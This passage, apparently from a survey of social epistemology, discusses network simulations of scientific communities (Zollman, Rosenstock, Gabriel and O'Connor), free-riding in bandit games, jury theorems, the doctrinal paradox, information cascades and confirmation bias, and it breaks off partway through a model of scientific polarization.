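Zollman ran the full simulation 10,000 times for each of three kinds of network with up to about ten members: the ring, the complete network, and the "wheel", which is a ring with one member linked to everyone. At every size, the ring found the better method most often and the complete network least often. When the complete network succeeded, it was much faster than the other two. It also became faster as it grew, whereas rings and wheels became slower.

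He then tested every possible network of three to six people. The six-person networks succeeded in between 80% and 90% of runs, and their average times ranged from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand. The best predictor of success was density, the share of possible links that exist, and less dense networks succeeded more often. How unequally the links were spread made no difference, which suggests that the wheel's problem is its number of links rather than the prominence of the person at its hub. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one would have split the group in two. The five fastest had every possible link or were missing at most three.

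To find out why, Zollman compared the complete six-person network with the most reliable one. He ran each only 100 times, so the figures are rough. After a disappointing round with the new method, about four times as many people changed methods in the complete network as in the other. When only one person was still using the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it a round later. People in the complete network had seen much the same evidence, which left their credences closer to one half, so new results could more easily change their choice of method.

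A network can settle permanently on the wrong method only when the new method is better. When the old method is better, every network ends up with it, because anyone who keeps using the new method keeps collecting evidence against it. In that case, a sparse network only takes longer to reach the right answer.

The ring provides transient diversity, a period in which people explore all the rival options for long enough to find the best one and then agree on it. A community can get this diversity in other ways, for instance if its members start with strong opinions that a few bad results cannot shift.

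### Exploration as a public good

Like the five doctors, Zollman's scientists are short-sighted and never use a method they believe to be inferior. A scientist who looked further ahead would sometimes try one to learn from it, but she alone would risk worse results, while all her colleagues could use the evidence.

In *Strategic Experimentation*, the economists Bolton and Harris (1999) analysed bandit problems in which several forward-looking people watch one another's results. Information is then a public good, so each person is tempted to wait for the others to supply it. But Bolton and Harris also found that if my trial today may lead you to experiment tomorrow, I have a reason to run it now to get your results sooner.

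*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Cripps, Keller and Rady 2003, which later appeared as Keller, Rady and Cripps 2005) analyzes a simpler case. A safe project pays a steady income *s*. A risky project is either worthless or good. A good one pays nothing until a breakthrough comes at an unpredictable time, and from then on it is worth an average income of *g*, which is more than *s*. A single breakthrough proves that the risky project is good, and the longer people try it without one, the less confident in it they become.

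A short-sighted researcher leaves the risky project when her credence that it is good falls below *s*/*g*. A forward-looking one who works alone holds out longer, until her credence reaches

cut-off = μ*s* ÷ ((μ + 1)(*g* − *s*) + μ*s*)

where μ is the rate at which she discounts future income divided by the rate at which a good project produces breakthroughs. Suppose a good project is worth twice the safe one, takes five years of work on average to produce a breakthrough, and the discount rate is 5% a year. Then μ is 0.25. The short-sighted researcher stops at a credence of 1/2 and the forward-looking one at 1/6. If the forward-looking researcher starts at 1/2, she will give the project about eight fruitless years before she quits, and she will miss a good project one time in five.

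Cripps and colleagues show that ten such researchers who share their results still stop at a credence of 1/6 if they all follow the same strategy and base it only on their current credence. Together they put in the same eight years of work that one would have done alone, and they also miss a good project one time in five. If they aimed to maximize the group's total income, each breakthrough would benefit ten people, which has the same effect in the formula as dividing μ by ten. They would then continue down to a credence of 1/42, put in almost nineteen years of work between them, and miss a good project about one time in forty.

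The encouragement that Bolton and Harris described does not help here, because a researcher can revive her colleagues' interest only by having a breakthrough, and after that she has nothing left to learn from them. The group does somewhat better when its members take turns at the risky project, and the more evenly they divide the work, the better it does.

How bad the problem is depends on what people can base their choices on. Hörner, Klein and Rady prove in *Overcoming Freeriding in Bandit Games* that fully efficient cooperation is possible in many such games if payoffs fluctuate continuously and players can respond to more than the current state of belief. Secrecy can also help. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, players who see one another's choices but not one another's results can sometimes reach the best outcome for the group, if they start out optimistic enough and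 successes are not too frequent. Zollman also found that less sharing can be better, but for a different reason. His ring protects people from bad luck, whereas secrecy removes some of the reward for waiting while others experiment.

Real people seem to wait. In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) had subjects play a game of this kind and found behaviour consistent with strategic free-riding. They also saw patterns that the theory of the best equilibrium does not predict, such as frequent switching and "lonely pioneers" who experimented alone.

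Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, applied this point to science by simulating scientists who work without any institution to direct them. They found that such a community explores too little, so encouraging unpopular and risky work can improve the outcome. Their scientists are epsilon-greedy learners in groups of eight, with a fixed chance of trying the option that looks worse. Groups connected in a ring earned more than those in a complete network when this chance was low, but less when it was high, so it is better for everyone to see everyone's results once individuals explore enough on their own.

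A free-riding researcher violates no norm of belief. Her credence is exactly what the evidence warrants, and she has worked out how much further evidence would be worth to her. The group does worse because she follows a norm of inquiry, that each person should choose the work with the best expected return to herself. Some philosophers would call that norm practical rather than epistemic. If they are right, the economists have shown a social dilemma about producing evidence, but little about how to respond to evidence. Zollman's model is less open to this objection because the norm it concerns, seeking out more of the evidence that already exists, is as plausible an epistemic norm as any.

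### Where the benefit of fewer links disappears

Zollman wrote in 2007 that changing the parameters would change how often the three networks succeeded but not their ranking. Rosenstock and colleagues tested this by comparing rings with complete networks over a much wider range of parameters, with success rates for the new method from 50.1% to 70%, batches of 1 to 6,000 trials, and groups of 4 to 100 people. They ran each setting at least 10,000 times.

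| What they varied | What they held fixed | Advantage of the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the new method | 10 people, 1,000 trials per round | under 2 percentage points at 51%, none from 52.5% upwards |
| Trials per round | 10 people, success rate of 51% | larger with smaller batches |
| Number of people | success rate of 50.1%, 1,000 trials per round | shrinks as the group grows, to 0.88 points with 100 people |

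All three changes have the same explanation. Fewer links help when a community has little evidence relative to the difficulty of the problem, because only then can a run of unlucky results mislead everyone. At a success rate of 52.5%, only about 5% of batches point the wrong way, and members of a complete network rarely see enough of them at once to be misled.

The delay caused by having fewer links does not shrink in the same way. With 100 people, the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs and took an average of 20 rounds. The ring found it every time but took an average of 1,977 rounds. In that setting, a community that settles on the wrong method also loses only one success in every thousand attempts. Mistakes could do more harm when the difficulty comes from small batches, as with the five doctors who treated two patients each, because the methods may then differ by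 much more.

Rosenstock and colleagues never found the ring less reliable than dense networks in Zollman's model, though at worst it was slower. Dense networks are more reliable in some other models, such as Kummerfeld and Zollman's with more exploratory scientists, and Holman and Bruner's, in which some members of the community only want to win the others over to their view. Rosenstock and colleagues also find it strange to recommend that people share less evidence just when good data are scarce. Scientists who keep testing both options, or who demand more data before they drop one, would avoid settling too early and still see all the evidence.

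The scientists in Zollman's 2007 model share only numbers, so they can't tell a colleague that her experiment was badly designed. Borg, Frey, Šešelja and Straßer built simulations, published in 2017 and 2018, in which scientists exchange arguments. Each theory consists of claims that other claims can attack, and the scientists learn of attacks and replies as they explore rival theories. Zollman reports in his 2025 survey of the field that whether communication helped in these simulations depended on how the scientists shared information and whether they would pass on arguments against their own theory. The harm from communication in the 2007 model may therefore arise partly because its scientists can't share criticism, which would give someone a chance to correct a misleading result.

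### The bacterial theory of ulcers

For years, the standard historical illustration of Zollman's model was Palmer's failure to find bacteria in the stomach. In the usual account, researchers pursued both the theory that bacteria caused peptic ulcers and the rival theory that stomach acid caused them until Palmer's study appeared in 1954. His staining method could not show the relevant spiral bacteria. Researchers then kept to the acid theory until the 1980s, when Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, the main cause of the disease. On this account, everyone behaved reasonably, but the community went wrong because one misleading result reached them all.

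Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether any bacterial research programme was left for Palmer to end in 1954. They searched PubMed for English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of peptic ulcers and analysed the text of 162. Only four named bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those just listed them among other factors. Words containing "acid" occurred in 145 of the papers. Most researchers seem to have dropped the bacterial theory at least a decade before Palmer published.

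They had several reasons. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not replicate their findings. One of them, Edward Rosenow, thought the infection began in places such as the teeth and tonsils and recommended surgery to remove it, which proved dangerous and impractical. Meanwhile, cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion worked well. A surge of ulcers among soldiers in the Second World War drew attention to stress, and by 1950 some researchers thought that several causes acted together. Few researchers faced the two-option choice that the model describes.

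The usual account was also hard to believe. A 1940 study, which Palmer cited, had already found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and warned that the kind of stain he later used was unsuitable. If Palmer's paper was as widely read as the account requires, many readers could have noticed the problem. Radomski and colleagues point out that wide circulation makes criticism more likely as well as acceptance, but Zollman's model leaves out the criticism.

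Their evidence covers only journal papers in English, and citation records from the period are too sparse to show how many people relied on Palmer. A theory can also die out in the way the model describes without Palmer's influence. The failed replications of the early work were misleading too, since they counted against particular microbes but may have discouraged people from looking for others. But nobody has shown that the theory would have lasted longer if fewer researchers had heard of those failures, which is the claim the case was supposed to illustrate.

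Replacing the example is difficult. Radomski and colleagues argue that a suitable case needs a community that pursued the better theory and then dropped it, mainly because misleading results had spread widely rather than because of dogmatism or prejudice. Premature rejections on this scale are rare. The best-known others are the rejections of Mendel's genetics and Wegener's continental drift, and neither seems to have been caused mainly by the spread of misleading results. More often, some scientists hold out, and the resulting controversy keeps both theories under consideration.

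### What the simulations can show

Even without a historical case, the simulations refute the claim that sharing more evidence among rational inquirers always makes the group more reliable. In them, more sharing makes the group less reliable only if people learn about an option solely by using it, seldom try an option that looks worse, and are few or have little data relative to the difficulty of the problem.

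Rosenstock and colleagues call models like Zollman's "how-potentially" stories, which point to something that might happen in real communities and so deserves investigation. They think readers have wanted more than this from Zollman's work. How common the effect is depends on how many communities meet the models' conditions, and nobody knows which real communities resemble which model. Rosenstock and colleagues became less confident that the effect is common because the result is sensitive to the model's parameters. The lack of a clear historical example is another reason for doubt, although Radomski and colleagues allow that the mechanism could be real but hard to detect if stronger influences usually mask it.

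Findings that hold across many models are a better guide to real science. Two such findings are that a community facing a hard problem needs transient diversity, whatever its source, and that the pattern of links between researchers matters little when the problem is easy. Learning how often sharing does harm would require measuring the conditions in working fields: how noisy a typical result is, how many groups are testing an unpopular option, and how many of them stop when they read that another group has failed.

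## Following and combining other people's judgements

The scientists in Zollman's simulations see one another's results, and they go wrong because they stop producing new results. Voters, diners and investors usually learn only what other people have concluded or chosen, not the evidence behind it. A group in this position may already have all the evidence it needs and still fail to use it.

### When a majority does better than its members

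The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority can be far more reliable than its individual members. His was the first of the jury theorems, which relate the quality of a group's decisions to its size, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* entry explains. It concerns a yes-or-no question, such as whether a defendant is guilty. It assumes that all jurors have the same chance of judging correctly, that this chance is above one half, and that their judgements are independent given the truth. If the number of jurors is odd, the majority is then right more often than any single juror, and its chance of being right approaches one as the jury grows.

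If eleven people vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the chance that a majority (at least six) is right is about 75%. For three such people the chance is about 65%, and for 101 it is about 98%.

Independence given the truth means that, once we fix whether the defendant is guilty, one juror's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Different jurors then tend to be wrong in different cases, and the correct votes outnumber the mistaken ones. If jurors all believe the same lying witness, they will make the same mistake, and adding more such jurors helps little. Jurors in a real trial hear the same witnesses, so the 98% figure is an ideal that few juries could reach.

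Suppose the eleven people also have an adviser who is right 70% of the time and whose errors are independent of theirs. If a member's own judgement conflicts with the adviser's, the odds are 14 to 9 that the adviser is right, so her total evidence supports deferring. Deferring raises her own accuracy from 60% to 70%. But if all eleven defer, they all vote for the adviser's answer, and the majority's accuracy falls from 75% to 70%.

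The harm does not begin with the first person who defers.

| Members who defer | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 75.3% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 76.0% | 73.4% | 71.1% | 70.0% |

If one or two members defer to the adviser, the group does better, because they bring a better judgement into the vote. If four defer, the group does worse than if nobody had. The adviser's opinion is about as strong as evidence as two members' judgements, and the group does worse when it counts that opinion many times and discards the deferring members' own judgements. If all eleven members voted on their own judgement and the group added two votes for the adviser's opinion, the majority would be right 79% of the time.

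Whether universal deference helps or harms a group thus depends on the group's epistemic goal, as with Melania's new method in Daoust's example. It does the most harm if the goal is for at least one member to find the truth. Eleven followers of one adviser all miss the truth 30% of the time, while eleven independent people almost never all miss it.

### Free-riding on other people's judgements

This can happen without an outside adviser, because a majority can serve as one. List and Pettit (2003) worry, in *An Epistemic Free-Riding Problem?*, that people who understand the jury theorem will stop meeting its conditions. If someone knows that the majority is more reliable than she is, she has a good reason to vote with it.

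This is harmless if everybody first states an honest opinion. Suppose each of eleven jurors is right 60% of the time, and guilt and innocence were equally likely at the start. Each juror says what she privately thinks, and then they vote. Those in the minority switch sides, so the vote is unanimous, and it is right 75% of the time, as often as a majority of the private opinions. The only loss is that an outsider who sees only the vote cannot tell how close the private opinions were. The majority's verdict is 60% likely to be right if they split 6–5, and 99% likely if they split 11–0.

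Problems arise when people follow others before stating their own opinion. List and Pettit describe ten jurors who vote by show of hands, one after another. Six of them privately judge correctly and four do not, so a secret ballot would give the right answer. But each juror votes with the majority so far, if there is one. All ten therefore vote correctly if three of the correct jurors happen to vote first, and incorrectly if three of the mistaken ones do. In the second case the vote looks like overwhelming evidence for the wrong answer, although everyone after the first two or three jurors has added nothing to it.

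List and Pettit point out that this is not quite a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting is the better choice whatever the other player does. Following the majority is the better choice if its members have judged for themselves, and List and Pettit think the temptation may fade once a juror suspects that the others are only followers. This is too optimistic when jurors vote in sequence. A later juror may know that everyone after the second merely followed, but the first two judged for themselves, and their two matching opinions still outweigh hers.

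They come closer to a prisoner's dilemma when forming an opinion takes work, as on a large committee that awards a prize. A member of an eleven-person committee who tosses a coin instead of studying the entries lowers the chance of a correct majority by two percentage points. On a committee of 101, she lowers it by about a tenth of a point, which may not seem worth a weekend's reading. If every member reasons this way and tosses a coin, the committee does no better than chance. The case has the same structure as the one in which researchers leave experiments to their colleagues, and it raises the same philosophical difficulty, because the lazy member gains free time while her own judgement gets worse. A juror who follows the majority becomes more accurate, so she is a better example for the independence thesis.

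It is less clear how often people face such situations. In *Epistemic Free Riding*, Dunn draws on experiments about group problem-solving to argue that groups will often be worse off because each member believes what is epistemically best for her to believe. Sylvan writes in *Critical Notice of Epistemic Consequentialism* that Dunn thought List and Pettit had not found realistic cases, and that Dunn supplied better ones. Sylvan rejects epistemic consequentialism, the view that a belief is justified by its tendency to promote epistemic goods such as true belief, but thinks we can recognise this kind of free-riding without accepting that view.

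List and Pettit consider two protections. One is a "happy flaw" in people's reasoning. If someone thinks her colleagues are as competent as she is, and then finds that most of them disagree with her, she may decide that they are less competent than she thought. This is irrational, since she did not doubt their competence before she heard their opinions, but it keeps her vote independent. The other is to have everyone vote at once or in secret. Secrecy rules out any discussion that would reveal people's opinions, so they cannot use it to catch one another's mistakes. It is also impossible for a scientific community, whose members publish their conclusions at different times.

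Secrecy does not help with a related problem that the political scientists Feddersen and Pesendorfer analysed in 1998. If a jury of twelve can convict only unanimously, a juror's vote matters only when the other eleven vote guilty. Suppose she assumes that they vote on their own judgement and that each is right 60% of the time. Then, when her vote matters, the defendant is 98% likely to be guilty even if she thinks him innocent. So she votes guilty whatever she thinks, and she can work this out without seeing any votes. If all twelve jurors reasoned this way, they would convict every defendant.

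### Consistent judges and an inconsistent court

A group that has to answer several connected questions may fail in another way, even when everyone votes sincerely and independently. Suppose the law holds a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. Three judges vote on each point.

| | Was the contract valid? | Did he break it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
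| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

In the doctrinal paradox, each judge applies the law correctly to what she believes about the facts. Yet a majority holds each of three views: that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he is not liable. Together, these views contradict the law that all three judges accept.

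The group's judgements here are inconsistent. *Collective Wisdom*, a paper on the theory of judgement aggregation, treats coherence as a standard for groups separate from accuracy, and argues that people would hardly call a court wise if it could not deliver even minimally coherent judgements. The paradox supports the first half of the independence thesis, since three people who each satisfy a norm of consistency form a group that violates it.

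The court can avoid the contradiction by voting on fewer questions. The defendant wins if the judges vote only on liability, but loses if they vote only on whether the contract was valid and whether he broke it, and then apply the law. Neither procedure is always more accurate. Suppose each judge is right about each fact 70% of the time, independently. When the contract was valid and the defendant broke it, a vote on the facts produces the right verdict 61% of the time and a vote on liability 49% of the time. When the contract was valid and he kept it, a vote on the facts is right 83% of the time and a vote on liability 89% of the time. Both procedures change how the court votes without requiring any judge to reason differently.

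### How an information cascade starts

A court can choose its procedure, but people who pick restaurants or buy shares act one after another, with nobody to collect their votes, and each sees what the earlier ones did. In an information cascade, successive people each rationally follow earlier choices, so their private evidence never becomes public.

The economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch devised the standard example in 1992. It uses two urns. In the white urn, two thirds of the balls are white and one third are black, and the black urn has the reverse proportions. An experimenter picks one urn at random. The players take turns to draw a ball, look at it in private, put it back and announce which urn they think it is. The experimenter pays each player who guesses correctly.

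A player is twice as likely to draw a white ball from the white urn as from the black one, so a white ball doubles the odds in favour of the white urn and a black ball halves them. Suppose the first two players draw white and the next three draw black.

| Player | Her ball | Odds for the white urn before she draws | Odds after she draws | Her guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | white | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | white |
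| 2 | white | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 | white |
| 3 | black | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | white |
| 4 | black | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | white |
| 5 | black | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | white |

Player 1's guess reveals her ball. So does Player 2's. If her ball had been black, her evidence would have been balanced, and the example assumes that a player in that position guesses the colour of her own ball. Player 3 therefore has evidence of two white balls and one black, so she guesses white even though her own ball is black. She would also have guessed white with a white ball, so Player 4 learns nothing from her guess. Player 4 is then in the same position as Player 3, and so is everyone after her. The five balls together favour the black urn by 2 to 1, but all five players have guessed white.

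In this game, the first two balls both point to the wrong urn with probability 1/9 and to the right urn with probability 4/9. Otherwise they cancel out and the next two players start afresh. One group in five therefore ends in a cascade on the wrong urn, however many players follow. If a hundred players showed one another their balls, the more common colour would identify the urn more than 99.9% of the time.

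Every player obeys the norm of following her total evidence, and may know that the others do too. Zollman takes the model to show that bubbles, fads and something like groupthink do not require biased individuals. The players still benefit from following one another. The tenth is right about 79% of the time, compared with 67% if she had only her own ball. The group fails only in comparison with what it could have learned from all its members' evidence.

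### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt ran the urn game in the laboratory in 1997, and most of their players behaved as the theory predicts. But when players' own ball conflicted with their total evidence, they followed the ball 26% of the time, according to Rich and Liu. Only 4% of guesses agreed with neither the ball nor the total evidence, so carelessness cannot account for most of the departures from the theory.

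Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and changed what they paid players for. The players guessed in random order, and each saw her own signal and all the earlier guesses.

| What earned a player money | What happened |
|---|---|
| Her own guess was correct | Cascades formed, as in Anderson and Holt's experiment |
| The majority's guess was correct | Cascades became much rarer |
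| Mainly, her guess agreed with the majority's | Substantial cascades formed |

Rich and Liu give cascade rates of around 78% when players were paid for being right themselves and around 97% when they were paid for conforming. The most telling result is that cascades were scarce when players were paid for the majority being right. A player who shares in the group's success has a selfish reason to reveal her ball, and people seem to have understood this. Some of those who go by their own ball can therefore learn from others, but see that an independent guess helps the group.

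Alevy, Haigh and List (2007), in *Information Cascades*, had professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade and a control group of students play games of this kind. They varied how strong the private signals were and how much the earlier guesses revealed, and collected more than 1,500 decisions. Rich and Liu report that when players of the standard game had to choose between joining a cascade and trusting their own signal, the traders declined to join 51% of the time and the students 39% of the time. The two groups earned similar amounts, and the traders joined fewer cascades on the wrong answer. Traders who traded more intensively also joined cascades less often.

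By the standard of Bayesian updating, the traders were less rational than the students, but they earned as much, so it is hard to call their independence a costly error. Alevy and colleagues found that the traders were better at judging the quality of public signals, which suggests that some of them kept to their own signal because they saw that the earlier guesses carried little information.

A player might also rely on her own ball because she expects the others to make mistakes. The calculation in the table assumes that the first two players reason perfectly. If she thinks each of them announces the wrong colour more than about a quarter of the time, her own ball is better evidence than their two guesses together. In Anderson and Holt's data, 4% of guesses were inexplicable, which suggests that such a player would be too suspicious, but she would not be ignoring her evidence.

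Other findings point to a real bias towards private information. Duffy et al. (2019) cite a meta-analysis of such experiments, which concluded that people generally give their private information too much weight and often fail to learn from others when they should. Zollman mentions an experiment in which people had to pay for their private signal and bought it too often. He declines to call the independent players irrational, because they may be acting out of altruism, though no experiment has confirmed this.

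### The third player's dilemma

Rich and Liu model the urn game as a prisoner's dilemma, an analogy that the philosopher David Coady had drawn in passing in 2006. The third player is the key one, because she is the first who may have to choose between her own ball and the earlier players' guesses. She cooperates by announcing the urn that her own ball favours and defects by following her total evidence. Rich and Liu simulated 400,000 rounds with ten players, in which everyone else followed their total evidence, and recorded how often each player guessed correctly.

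| Player | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 3 defects | 67% | 67% | 74% | 74% | 77% | 77% | 79% | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Player 3 cooperates | 67% | 67% | 67% | 74% | 79% | 79% | 81% | 81% | 82% | 82% |

By cooperating, Player 3 loses an average of seven percentage points in accuracy, and everyone from the fifth place on gains two or three. Her loss comes from the 22% of rounds in which the first two guesses agree with each other and conflict with her ball. In those rounds, her chance of being right drops from two thirds to one third. The later players gain a third piece of evidence. After two guesses of "white", an honest "black" from Player 3 cuts the odds for the white urn from 4:1 to 2:1. If Player 4 also draws a black ball, the evidence is evenly balanced and the cascade has not formed.

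In a single round, Player 3 makes a sacrifice but faces no dilemma, because she gets nothing back. The dilemma arises when the same people play repeatedly in different places. Rich and Liu assume that cooperating lowers Player 3's payoff by 7 and raises a later player's by 3. They leave out rounds in which a player comes first, second or fourth, since Player 3's choice doesn't affect her in those rounds. Let *p* be the share of the remaining rounds in which she is third. With ten players and random places, *p* is 1/7. Her average payoffs are then as follows:

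| | Others cooperate when they are third | Others defect when they are third |
|---|---|---|
| **She cooperates when she is third** | 3(1 − *p*) − 7*p* = 1.57 | −7*p* = −1 |
| **She defects when she is third** | 3(1 − *p*) = 2.57 | 0 |

She gains 1 by defecting whatever the others do, yet everyone gets 1.57 if all cooperate and nothing if all defect. This is a prisoner's dilemma only if mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection, so 3(1 − *p*) must exceed 7*p*, that is, *p* must be below 3/10. If she is in third place more often than that, she loses too often for the others' cooperation to make up for it.

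The benefit of 3 is slightly too high, because the six later players gain 14 points in total, an average of 2.3 each. Using that average lowers the value of mutual cooperation from 1.57 to 1 and the limit on *p* to 1/4. With ten players in random order, *p* is still well within that limit.

Cooperation can be worthwhile when the game is repeated. Rich and Liu calculate that players can sustain it with a strategy such as "tit for tat" (cooperating at first, then copying what the other player did last time) if the chance of another round is at least 0.4. But it is hard to know who has defected. When the first two players say "white" and the third agrees, she may be following the crowd or she may have drawn a white ball, which happens 60% of the time in that situation. Her colleagues can judge her reasonably only over many rounds, and only if they learn the right answer at the end of each. Laboratory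 groups and stock traders may meet these conditions, but strangers who choose a restaurant from an online ranking mostly do not.

The reconstruction gives a reason why sensible people might break a cascade, which weakens the case for treating cascades as evidence for the second half of the independence thesis. Separating what a player says from what she believes weakens that case further. A cooperative third player may announce "black" while correctly believing that the urn is white. She then violates no norm of belief, but she gives up the accuracy of her announcement and the money that goes with it.

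### What breaks a cascade

A cascade can last forever even if it rests on very little evidence. In the urn game, ten guesses of "white" in a row justify odds of only 4 to 1, because the last eight add no evidence. Someone who drew three balls instead of one, all of them black, would have evidence of 8 to 1 for black, so she should guess black. Everyone after her could then infer from her guess that something unusual had happened. As Zollman notes, the economists Smith and Sørensen proved that a group will eventually settle on the truth if there is always some chance that a member receives a signal strong enough to outweigh any amount of social information.

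Zollman describes a study in which Ziegelmeyer and colleagues gave players a signal strong enough to justify breaking a cascade, but some still followed the crowd. The players did not realise that they should ignore the later guesses. Anyone who treats ten guesses as ten independently drawn balls will put the odds at 1,024 to 1, so no ordinary amount of private evidence will change her mind.

Rich and Liu, however, cite experiments in which wrong cascades tended to correct themselves when the game went on for longer. This makes sense if some players occasionally guess by their own ball, since each such guess gives the group new evidence. For the same reason, it can be sensible to trust a cascade more the longer it has lasted, if independent players have had many chances to contradict it and few have done so.

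The simplest way to remove the conflict between individual and group is for people to share their evidence as well as their verdicts. The third player could say, "I drew a black ball, but I think the urn is white." She would keep her accuracy of 74%, and later players would know which ball she drew. If everyone did this, the tenth player would be right about 86% of the time, compared with 79% in a cascade and 82% when the third player sacrifices the accuracy of her own guess. The conflict arose only from the rule that players may announce an urn and nothing else.

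Unlike in Zollman's simulations, more sharing is safe here because each urn player receives a ball regardless of what the others have announced. The remedy is harder to apply outside the laboratory. An investor who has paid for her research has good reason to keep it to herself, and someone who judges job candidates from long experience may be unable to say what her evidence is.

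## Stubbornness, confirmation bias and debate

Sharing evidence helps only if people pay attention to what they receive, and most people pay more attention to evidence they like. This tendency to seek out, believe and remember whatever fits one's present opinion, and to neglect the rest, is called confirmation bias. In 1979 the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper gave people with firm views on the death penalty new evidence for and against the claim that it deters crime. The evidence hardly changed anyone's opinion.

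Confirmation bias makes a person slower to correct her mistakes, but it could help her group in two ways. Someone who clings to a theory after bad results will keep working with it, so her colleagues continue to get evidence about it. Someone who wants to win an argument will look harder for flaws in the other side's case than a neutral listener would.

### Strong opinions at the start

Zollman studied the first possibility in 2010 with a new version of his simulation, in which the scientists know neither method's success rate. Each scientist's opinion of a method works like a record of α imaginary successes and β imaginary failures, to which she adds the real results she sees. She expects the method to succeed at the rate

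expected success rate = α ÷ (α + β)

Someone who starts with 2 successes and 2 failures expects a success rate of 50%, and three failures in a row lower her estimate to 29%. Someone who starts with 500 of each also expects 50%, but the same three failures lower her estimate only to 49.9%. Both follow Bayes' rule, but the second is more stubborn because her starting numbers are larger.

As in 2007, every scientist tries the method she thinks better 1,000 times per round. One method succeeds 50% of the time and the other 49.9%. A group succeeds if all its members use the better method after 10,000 rounds. When Zollman drew the starting numbers at random from between 0 and 4, the ring again did best and the complete network worst. He then raised the upper limit for groups of seven. Raising it to 1,000 changed little, and at around 3,000 the networks did about equally well. With much higher limits,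 the complete network was by far the best, and the ring did worse than it had with flexible members.

Suppose a scientist starts with 6,000 successes and 2,000 failures for the worse method, so she expects it to work 75% of the time. With average luck, she must see two million trials before her estimate falls to 50%. If all seven members of a complete network are using that method, this takes fewer than 300 rounds. In a ring, where she sees only her own results and those of her two neighbours, it takes almost 700, or 2,000 if both neighbours prefer the other method. In a complete network, stubbornness stops people from dropping a good method after a few bad results, and people share enough evidence to overcome the stubbornness later. In a ring, the evidence arrives too slowly, and many groups still disagreed when the simulation ended.

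Stubbornness and sparse links each help a community on their own, but together they harm it. Popper had written that "a limited amount of dogmatism is necessary for progress", and Zollman's result suggests that the right limit depends on how much evidence people share. The harm depends on a deadline, because Zollman counted every group that had not agreed after 10,000 rounds as a failure. That deadline is more than generous, since it allows each scientist ten million trials.

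### Scientists who reject unwelcome results

Zollman's stubborn scientists still accept every result they see. Gabriel and O'Connor adapted his 2010 model to study scientists who reject some of what their colleagues report. A scientist always accepts her own results. When a colleague reports a result, she considers how probable it was in the light of her present beliefs, and

chance that she accepts it = λᵗ

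where λ is that probability and *t* measures her intolerance. If *t* is 0, she accepts everything. If she thought a result had a 5% chance of occurring, she accepts it 22% of the time when *t* is 0.5, and 5% of the time when *t* is 1.

The more intolerant the scientists were, the more often the group settled on the better method. This held in ring, wheel, complete and random networks, and also when scientists judged a report only by which method it favoured. The explanation is the same one Zollman gave for the ring. Scientists keep using a method that a colleague's bad luck would otherwise have persuaded them to drop.

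Gabriel and O'Connor call this bias moderate, but the formula makes scientists reject most of what they hear, including results they expect. Suppose a scientist has recorded 500 successes and 500 failures. She thinks a report of exactly 500 successes in 1,000 trials has a probability of about 1.8%, because many nearby numbers are almost as likely. A report of 450 has a probability of about 0.15%. If *t* is 0.5, she accepts the first report 13% of the time and the second 4% of the time. She favours the result she expects, but she usually rejects both. Some of the benefit may therefore come from reduced communication, as in a ring, rather than from confirmation bias. A comparison with scientists who discard the same share of reports at random would separate the two effects.

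In a second version, scientists reject every report whose probability falls below a fixed threshold. Groups could then split permanently, because each side found the other's results too improbable to consider. Higher thresholds made agreement on either method rarer, and with the strictest thresholds almost every group split. A low threshold sometimes slightly increased the share of members with true beliefs, but high thresholds reduced it. *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning 2* (2026) warns again that people who resist contrary evidence too strongly cannot give up bad beliefs.

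In these simulations, the helpful kind of bias differs from the harmful kind by giving every report some chance of acceptance. The group then always agrees eventually, though this may take a very long time. Gabriel and O'Connor point out that if they had stopped the simulations early, the two kinds of bias would have looked much more alike. Bias brought little benefit when the problem was easy. In a talk at the LSE, Zollman described another simulation in which biased scientists outperformed an equivalent unbiased community. Small changes in the community's social structure could turn its performance from excellent to abysmal, so encouraging bias in a real field whose structure nobody has mapped would be risky.

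### Distrust of people who disagree

Gabriel and O'Connor's scientists judge a report by its content. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall simulated scientists who judge it by its source, and trust a colleague less the more her beliefs differ from their own. They used Zollman's 2007 model with complete networks. A scientist who is unsure whether a reported result really occurred updates by a rule called Jeffrey conditionalization:

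new credence = trust × (her credence if the result occurred) + (1 − trust) × (her credence if it did not)

Trust here is her probability that the result occurred. It is 1 when the two scientists agree completely and falls as their credences move apart. Once their credences are 1/*m* apart, where *m* is a mistrust factor, trust is so low that the report has no effect on her. If *m* is 2, for example, she ignores anybody whose credence is at least 0.5 away from hers.

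Suppose a new method succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time, and an old one succeeds 50% of the time. Ian has a credence of 0.6 that the new method is better, and Jill has a credence of 0.2. Ian tries it and gets seven successes in ten, which raises his credence to 0.88. If Jill trusted his report completely, her credence would rise to 0.56 and she would start using the new method. If she were certain he had not got that result, it would fall to 0.17. When *m* is 2, her trust in the report is only 0.26, so her new credence is 0.26 × 0.56 + 0.74 × 0.17, or about 0.27. The gap between them has grown from 0.4 to 0.61. Jill will now ignore all of Ian's results, however good, unless his credence falls, and she has no results of her own that could change her mind.

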